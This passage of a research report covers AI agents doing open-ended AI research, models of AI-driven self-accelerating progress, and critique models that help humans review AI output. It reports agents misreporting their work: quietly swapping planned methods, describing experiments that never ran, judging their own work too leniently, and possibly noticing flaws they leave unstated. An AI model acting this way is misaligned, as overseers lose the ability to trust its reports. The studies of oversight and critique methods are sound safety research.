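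Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They invited collaborators with other views, described their disagreements and released the expert reviews. The scores were low enough that a moderate bias would probably not have changed the verdict on these two papers. It is much less certain that agents would fail on most research questions, because two papers are a very small sample.

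Blind review would avoid some of this bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also pick the luckiest run by cheaply generating many papers and reporting only the one that is accepted.

### One acceptance in four attempts

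In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) avoided that last problem by reporting their failures. They built a system of six agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan experiments and outline papers, while Claude Code did the programming and the writing. Starting from more than 135 existing papers, they selected four ideas to carry out, after asking the researchers whose papers had led to those ideas how good and feasible the ideas were.

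Three of the four projects failed. The fourth produced a paper showing why one method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) can fail. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated the paper a borderline accept.

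The three failures shared a problem that Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift. When the work got difficult, the coding agent replaced the planned method with something simpler and more familiar. In one project, it was supposed to combine two techniques for planning ahead. After it ran into time limits with 1% of the training steps complete, it switched to a standard method and described this as in line with cutting-edge research. The resulting code might have run well, but it would have tested a different idea.

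People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They stopped most of the failed experiments themselves. They also edited the successful paper with Claude Code in two rounds before submitting it to the conference, and toned down overoptimistic claims in the second round.

The models in this study are old, and one success in four is weak evidence of how often newer ones would succeed. But all three finished papers from the two studies reported mainly negative results. A failed attempt can provide material for such a paper, while a positive result requires finding something that works. Negative results can be valuable when the experiments are strong enough to rule something out, but the NeurIPS authors thought theirs were not.

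### Newer models and shallower ideas

Newer models seem to report their work more accurately, though not reliably. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a test in which nine agents wrote 135 papers on questions set by scientists. Reviewers found integrity problems in 114 of them. Some papers described experiments that never took place, and others conflicted with the experimental logs or the agents' own code.

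GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity review, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for the more recent Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' papers passed. With so few papers per agent, some of these differences may be due to chance. No paper met all of the scientists' criteria, and in 58 of 64 cases the reviewers judged that an agent had been too lenient in assessing its own work.

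Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own real work tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for employees. But Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have, so the 15% may soon be out of date.

A different objection is that AI progress may not depend on agents producing original papers. METR (2026) examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and credited shallow and moderate changes with roughly 21x of a 31x speed-up. One record came from switching to a newly released programming tool, which made training 30% faster. Deeper ideas also appeared throughout the contest, including Muon, a new way of updating a model during training that the makers of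 some much larger models later adopted.

Agents already do well at the shallower kind of improvement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the speedrun without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, so some of the judgement missing from the NeurIPS projects can also matter when a task has a clear score.

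A similar contest in image recognition shows that having an idea and choosing to test it are separate skills. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, two models made training about 23% faster, mostly by shortening an unnecessarily long schedule. Both considered starting the training on smaller images, the idea that let Fable beat the existing record, but neither tried it.

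AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the NeurIPS study's team, accepts that agents can speed up work with a clear score, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubts that this will be enough for explosive progress. The two case studies can't settle whether it will be, because they show what agents failed to do and not how much of AI development depends on those tasks.

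### When checking takes as long as the research

A laboratory could still benefit from agents that often fail, as long as it can quickly tell which results are sound. If an agent may have left failed runs out of its report or substituted a different method, somebody has to read the code and logs and perhaps repeat the experiments.

Suppose a researcher could do a project herself in *T* days. An agent delivers a version overnight, which she needs *c* days to check. With probability *p* the work is sound and she is finished. Otherwise, she does the project herself. On average she spends

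*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

days on it. If the project takes her 20 days, the check takes 5 and a quarter of the agent's projects are sound, this comes to 5 + 0.75 × 20 = 20 days. The agent has saved her nothing, even though it works overnight. In general, she saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*.

If three quarters of the projects are sound, her average falls to 10 days, so she works twice as fast. Cutting the check from five days to half a day would bring the average to 5.5 days and make her 3.6 times as fast. So as agents improve, easier checking speeds up her work by a larger factor.

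The calculation is too pessimistic if she can use something from a failed project. The NeurIPS agents produced working code, literature reviews and a few minor findings that interested the authors, and these might shorten a second attempt. The calculation also assumes that her check catches every error.

Checking agents' work can take a long time. According to AI as Normal Technology, the NeurIPS team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. They wanted to understand the failures as well as judge the results, so a check that only judges the results should take less time. More candid reports would also make checking easier. If Fable 5 and Sol had listed every rerun and named the methods they had borrowed, Epoch's researchers would have known which gains to discount before opening the transcripts.

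## Whether faster research tasks bring advanced AI sooner

If coding takes up 40% of a research project and an assistant makes it four times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 1.4

times as fast. But finishing projects sooner doesn't produce better AI systems by itself. The projects have to find something useful, and a company then has to train a model that uses it.

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for new proposals. Google used it on a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

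These two figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 70 separate gains of 1%. But the agent also cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which makes further small gains easier to look for.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so an AI system helped speed up the training of the models it depends on. This completes one cycle of the feedback loop Cotra described in 2023, but a 1% speedup hardly makes the next improvement easier to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps produce further improvements.

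### From better algorithms back to more research

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues built an economic model of a loop in which better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models do more of the research, and more research finds better algorithms. The economic model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which triples if a new method can train an AI model to the same level with a third of the computing power.

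The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If 1% more research effort produced 0.5% more discoveries, for example, the elasticity would be 0.5. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the share of an improvement that comes back. Cunningham and colleagues arrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

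return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, after accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. When the product is above 1, a 1% improvement leads to more than another 1%, and progress speeds up even if the company adds no staff or chips. When it is below 1, each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last.

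One estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have AI companies' staff and their computing power for experiments, so the return is about 1.

Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, with each additional point treated as the same proportional step. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

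Nobody has measured the response of research to capability properly, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be. Calling it *e*, the condition becomes

1 × 6.5 × *e* > 1, or *e* > 0.15

Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 7 points, which at that rate would triple research effort. AI would then supply the growth in effort that companies now get by hiring people and buying chips.

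The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any uplift on engineering work. Anthropic's staff later estimated their uplift at 4x. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

per point. With this figure, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort only about 1.9-fold, and the company has to supply the rest of the tripling itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

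They consider the 4x figure very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work, and they cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a third of the weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour contributes only about 0.03 per point. On the other hand, the staff gave the 4x figure for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines one model's uplift with another model's score.

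A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. With *e* at 0.087, the product of the three terms is 0.56, so an improvement of 1% leads to another 0.56%, then about 0.32%, and so on. If the elasticities stay constant and outside inputs keep growing as before, algorithms eventually improve

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

times as fast as they would without the loop. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast is therefore compatible with a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. If the company stopped adding people and computing power, progress would slow down again.

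### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. The following calculations, which are not theirs, show how much the verdict depends on the inputs.

With their other numbers unchanged, research effort would have had to grow by a factor of

e^(16/6.5) ≈ 12

over the 16 points to reach the threshold, three times the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. By autumn, the staff did report an uplift of 12. But they were using a more capable internal model, and every further ECI point raises the required factor by 17%. If that model scores 8 points more than Opus 4.8, the factor is 40. METR also gave the staff's figure very little weight.

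However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent change. The staff's estimate had doubled in the few months since Claude Mythos 5. If both estimates were right and described research effort as a whole, the doubling would put the loop above the threshold as long as the two models were fewer than 4.5 points apart. The average would be slow to show this because it also includes the period when AI helped very little.

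The verdict is also sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 3x a year for pretraining, but they also list two estimates for the whole process of building a model, one of 3.5x and one of 10x. If efficiency grows tenfold each year while research effort still triples, the return to research rises from 1 to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The condition becomes

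2.1 × 6.5 × *e* > 1, or *e* > 0.07

and an uplift of 4x is now enough. An uplift of 2x gives ln 2 / 16, or about 0.04, which is still too low.

However, it's questionable to change only the growth of efficiency, because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If faster growth in effort produced the faster progress, the return to research may not have risen.

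The tenfold figure also fits poorly with the 6.5. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year. With algorithmic efficiency tripling as well, ECI scores should rise by about

6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 17

points a year, which is fairly close to the 14 that Epoch AI measured. With efficiency growing tenfold, they should rise by 25. To get back to 14, one would have to lower the 6.5 to about 3.7, which raises the threshold again:

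| Assumptions | *e* needed | With 4x uplift (0.09) | With 2x uplift (0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 3x a year | 0.15 | Below | Below |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year | 0.07 | Above | Below |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year, 6.5 lowered to 3.7 | 0.13 | Below | Below |

This check is also rough, because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. That makes the change to "above" less convincing, but the original conclusion also has little margin for error. A doubling of the true value of *e* could overturn it, and it would be surprising if *e* stayed constant while agents went from finishing code snippets to running experiments.

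### If AI did all the research

The most developed case for acceleration assumes that AI can already do every part of AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether progress would then speed up even with a fixed stock of chips.

In a toy model, one AI system writes one paper a month. After two papers, researchers know enough to make the system twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four copies need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of copies keeps growing.

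If the second doubling takes only three papers, two copies finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real systems would hit physical limits first. If each doubling instead needs twice as many papers as the last, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and every doubling takes the same time. Progress speeds up below that rate and slows down above it.

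Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' model has a closely related parameter, the return to research, which they set at 1, right at that threshold.

The estimate of *r* from past data is about 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. In four less relevant areas, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson think these figures are too low for AI as a whole because they leave out improvements made after the main stage of training and new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. They therefore raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had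 more computing power every year, and the AI systems in this scenario would not.

They put the chance of such an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown. That range seems reasonable given how much it depends on judgement. The adjustments are about as large as the difference between a clear explosion and a clear fizzle, so the historical data can't be used to determine which would happen.

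Software could still improve quickly in a fizzle. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to present progress from software and hardware combined. These improvements would also come when AI systems could already do all AI research.

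None of this predicts when AI will be able to do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is more useful for the present, when AI does only part of the work.

### What could hold the loop back

A shortage of computing power for experiments looks like the most serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. OpenAI's researchers already seem to have more experiments waiting than they can run, and a million AI systems doing research would still have to share the same computing power.

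Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If someone finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of that size. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI systems with plenty of time to think could catch bugs before a run starts and stop the run once its result is clear.

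Small experiments save computing power only if their results hold for larger models. As the best models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn about them, which would eliminate the savings. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements apparently help only when a lot of computing power is used, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might gain much less from them.

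One reply is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for methods that suit smaller models instead. Nobody has tested this on the scale that matters. An attempt to estimate how well researchers can replace computing power in AI R&D was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

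Even with enough chips, training a large model takes months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each run takes three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into

2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8

months. But a gain that shortens training can't also be used to make the model bigger, so this slows the improvement from one model to the next.

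Diminishing returns could also weaken the loop. When METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, they made cheap gains at first but stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that paying for more hours from the same agent quickly stops helping.

A more capable agent might find improvements that the first one missed, so a plateau for one model doesn't show that the loop has ended. But some improvements are limited. For example, a kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model building than with others, which would cause "growth spurts" that stall when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

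Eth and Davidson argue that training efficiency is probably still far from its limit. By their rough estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers were already training models with close to 10^26 in early 2025. If a brain needs only about a hundredth of the computation to learn, training can presumably become far more efficient. The comparison depends on a very uncertain estimate of what a brain computes, and it does not show how hard the gains would be to find.

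Data could be another bottleneck. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms came from better data, such as cleaner text for pretraining. Filtering text may give only a one-time gain, but AI systems can also write new training material and build environments for models to practise in. This works best where a computer can check the answers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, guesses that accounting properly for data would make his forecasts slightly later.

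The agents in the NeurIPS study showed poor research judgement, choosing weak experiments and giving up good ideas too early. Newer evidence is more favourable to AI, though it comes from narrower tests. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers, but researchers usually have to choose a direction without knowing whether anyone will be able to verify the choice.

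If judgement lags, progress may speed up only for some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Models could become much better at optimising code and proving theorems, and use those skills to improve further, while getting only slightly better at running a business or understanding a patient. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rule this out.

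According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. This finding is probably the best evidence against the objections, since METR had access to the company's internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR examined each one.

The basic calibration also leaves out money. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips help produce better models. This could keep AI progress accelerating even if the loop through algorithms alone is too weak. But building data centres takes longer than changing code, and people can block construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

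### What the forecasts assume

The simplest forecasts extend a trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of task models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Going from 16 hours, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. That takes 10 months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one, so models would reach a working month in early 2027 or early 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a doubling time between these two rates, having shortened its estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

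These dates are estimates of when models might complete month-long tasks like METR's half the time, not of when a company could do without its engineers. It's unclear whether any time horizon would be long enough for that, which is one reason the group now prefers a method based on uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

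They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, because an uplift of 1 means no gain. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2

doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If the uplift were already 4x, the wait would be about 13 months.

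The doubling time is the weakest of the three numbers. It is based on surveys in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another seven months later. If those figures are taken literally, the gain over 1x doubled every two months. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly because the later model was ahead of the trend and partly because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower. Some of the increase may also come from a change in method, since the 1.25x figure is a median from people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the 4x figure is a geometric mean from a different survey.

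The AI Futures Project also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is a little reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or a voluntary slowdown.

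In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. He has seen much more of Anthropic's internal work than most forecasters have, but his company benefits when people take its technology seriously. Such a system would not necessarily start a self-sustaining acceleration, because its successor might be only slightly better.

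In 2025, forecasters outside the companies gave much lower odds of rapid acceleration. In a METR pilot study published that August, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company was a good part of the way to that tripling by October 2026.

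The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait for advanced AI in general. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI under the report's definition, an AI must do better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so an automated coder could exist long before AGI.

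The results of such surveys depend heavily on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. It also finds that people with the same information and definitions often disagree, and that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods work. Language models did the primary drafting of the report, and people directed, checked and revised it.

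METR's November report changed several forecasts within days. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought new data, hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. In August they had thought progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

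Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the update all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

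These revisions depend heavily on METR's estimate of a doubling, which has a range of 1.3x to 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the part of the speed-up due to AI is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

for the central figure, but only 1.2 at the bottom of the range and 2.4 at the top. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x for 2026. At the bottom of METR's range, he would have been right, and there would be little reason to move the forecasts at all.

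## Models that point out flaws to a human evaluator

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat models, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If evaluators consistently miss some kind of error, training does nothing to remove it, and if the error makes an answer look better, training encourages it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that models may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss.

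A critique model is trained to point out flaws in another model's output for a human evaluator. Researchers hope that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The critique model pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name would also pass. Someone who reads only the code could easily approve the code, but anyone who reads the comment can confirm the flaw by trying "/safedir-old".

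### Hidden flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this idea at OpenAI. Paid labellers wrote questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, along with short summaries that answered them. After a model learned to write such summaries, the labellers wrote critiques of the model's summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. The researchers trained the same model to imitate both the summaries and the critiques.

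They then asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in new summaries. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labellers also found more serious ones.

To test whether labellers were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted ones. So the model's suggestions did help, although assisted labellers still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. The task was also fairly easy for people, who needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

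Less encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues found evidence that a model can detect flaws it doesn't describe. They had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model predicted which answer was less likely to have flaws. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. If the model could explain every flaw it detected, the second method should work about as well as the first. On summaries the second method worked less well, and the gap was about the same for small and large models.

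This matters because an evaluator who is told only that something is wrong still has to search for the flaw. But the model might have recognised the style of a labeller whose summaries tended to be poor, without detecting any particular error, so the gap doesn't prove that it had found specific flaws and left them unstated. The gap also varied by task, and was reversed on addition problems.

### Teaching a critic with planted bugs

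McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved on to code with CriticGPT, a critique model based on GPT-4. A rater who doesn't know where the bugs are can't tell which critique missed one, so they did not rely on people rating critiques of ordinary code.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bug, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

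For comparison, people from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors paid to review the code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because some lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries. Engineers who know a codebase well might do better.

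It is less clear how much better CriticGPT does than people on bugs that ChatGPT makes by itself. The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of such cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out. Some second raters may have believed false criticisms, and OpenAI acknowledges that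 this sometimes happens.

Invented and trivial problems were much more common in CriticGPT's critiques than in people's, though less common than in ChatGPT's. Human reviewers who were given CriticGPT's comments as a first draft often deleted some and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented or trivial problems. They were also more thorough than critiques by people working alone, though those contained the fewest false claims.

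People and the critic model together did better than either alone at finding many bugs without reporting many that didn't exist. The model suggested places to look, and people rejected many of its bad suggestions.

### How many false alarms is a bug worth?

A critic that makes more comments will usually catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this by generating many critiques and picking the one with the highest total of

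reward model's score + *b* × number of passages criticised

where a larger *b* favours longer critiques. They did not know which setting would be best for training a model.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI approached the same choice for a later code reviewer. They wanted comments for which this value is as high as possible:

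*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 100 code changes contain ten serious bugs. The critic makes 10 comments on a cautious setting, 6 of them correct, and 60 on an aggressive setting, 9 of them correct. Each comment takes 15 minutes to check, each false alarm wastes another 15 minutes, and each bug caught saves five hours of later repairs.

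| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 4 | 51 |
| Hours saved by catching bugs | 30 | 45 |
| Hours spent on comments | 3.5 | 27.75 |
| Net hours saved | 26.5 | 17.25 |

The cautious setting is better here, even though it misses four bugs. If a missed bug takes up twenty hours, the aggressive setting is better, by about 152 hours to 116. The two settings are equally good when a missed bug takes up roughly eight hours.

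This assumes that people read every comment. If 51 false alarms cause them to skip half of the comments at random, they catch only 4.5 bugs on average, fewer than with the cautious critic. Trębacz and colleagues chose a cautious reviewer because developers bypass tools that are slow or noisy. That choice is sensible for ordinary bugs but may be wrong for rare, very harmful problems, such as deliberate sabotage by a model.

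### Code reviewers in daily use

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, and Trębacz and colleagues say it wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Their newer reviewer can read a whole codebase and run programs. By late 2025 it was checking every pull request inside OpenAI. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive system, in which several agents look for bugs, try to rule out false alarms and rank what is left. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before the company introduced the system to 54% by March 2026. In one case the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't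 have caught the problem themselves.

Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This probably understates the errors, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. OpenAI's 52.7% doesn't measure accuracy either, since people may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change. In a November 2025 talk about OpenAI's system, Trębacz recalled several comments on her code that she first thought were wrong. It took her an hour of close study to find that the reviewer was right.

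Outside the companies, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. Developers resolved 73% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67% from Cursor and 55% from OpenAI's Codex. The best predictor of whether they resolved a comment was whether it included a code suggestion they could apply directly. They resolved long and complicated comments less often. Developers may therefore be responding partly to how easy a fix is, and a subtle problem that needs a long explanation may go unaddressed.

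To find out why some comments stayed unresolved, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions. In 112 cases the developers said the code was intentional, and in 67 they said the reviewer was wrong. In another 114 they had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Only about 7% of all unresolved comments received a reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

"Resolved" here mostly means that somebody closed the discussion, which doesn't guarantee that the bug was fixed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and all negative numbers but accepts −3. A programmer might fix it for negative numbers and close the discussion while the function still accepts zero. Even after a complete fix, a later change elsewhere in the program can bring the bug back. Alenezi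 tested this only on artificial code histories, so it isn't clear how often it happens in real projects.

These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewers miss, because people can only accept or reject comments the reviewers made. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tried to estimate this from past failures and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be a considerable improvement, though the other two thirds would still have reached users.

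### Is this scalable oversight?

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim seems too strong if such protocols include critique models. McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT as a scalable oversight method, and Trębacz called its successor "scalable oversight in practice". People at OpenAI use the successor's criticisms every day to judge code that AI systems have written.

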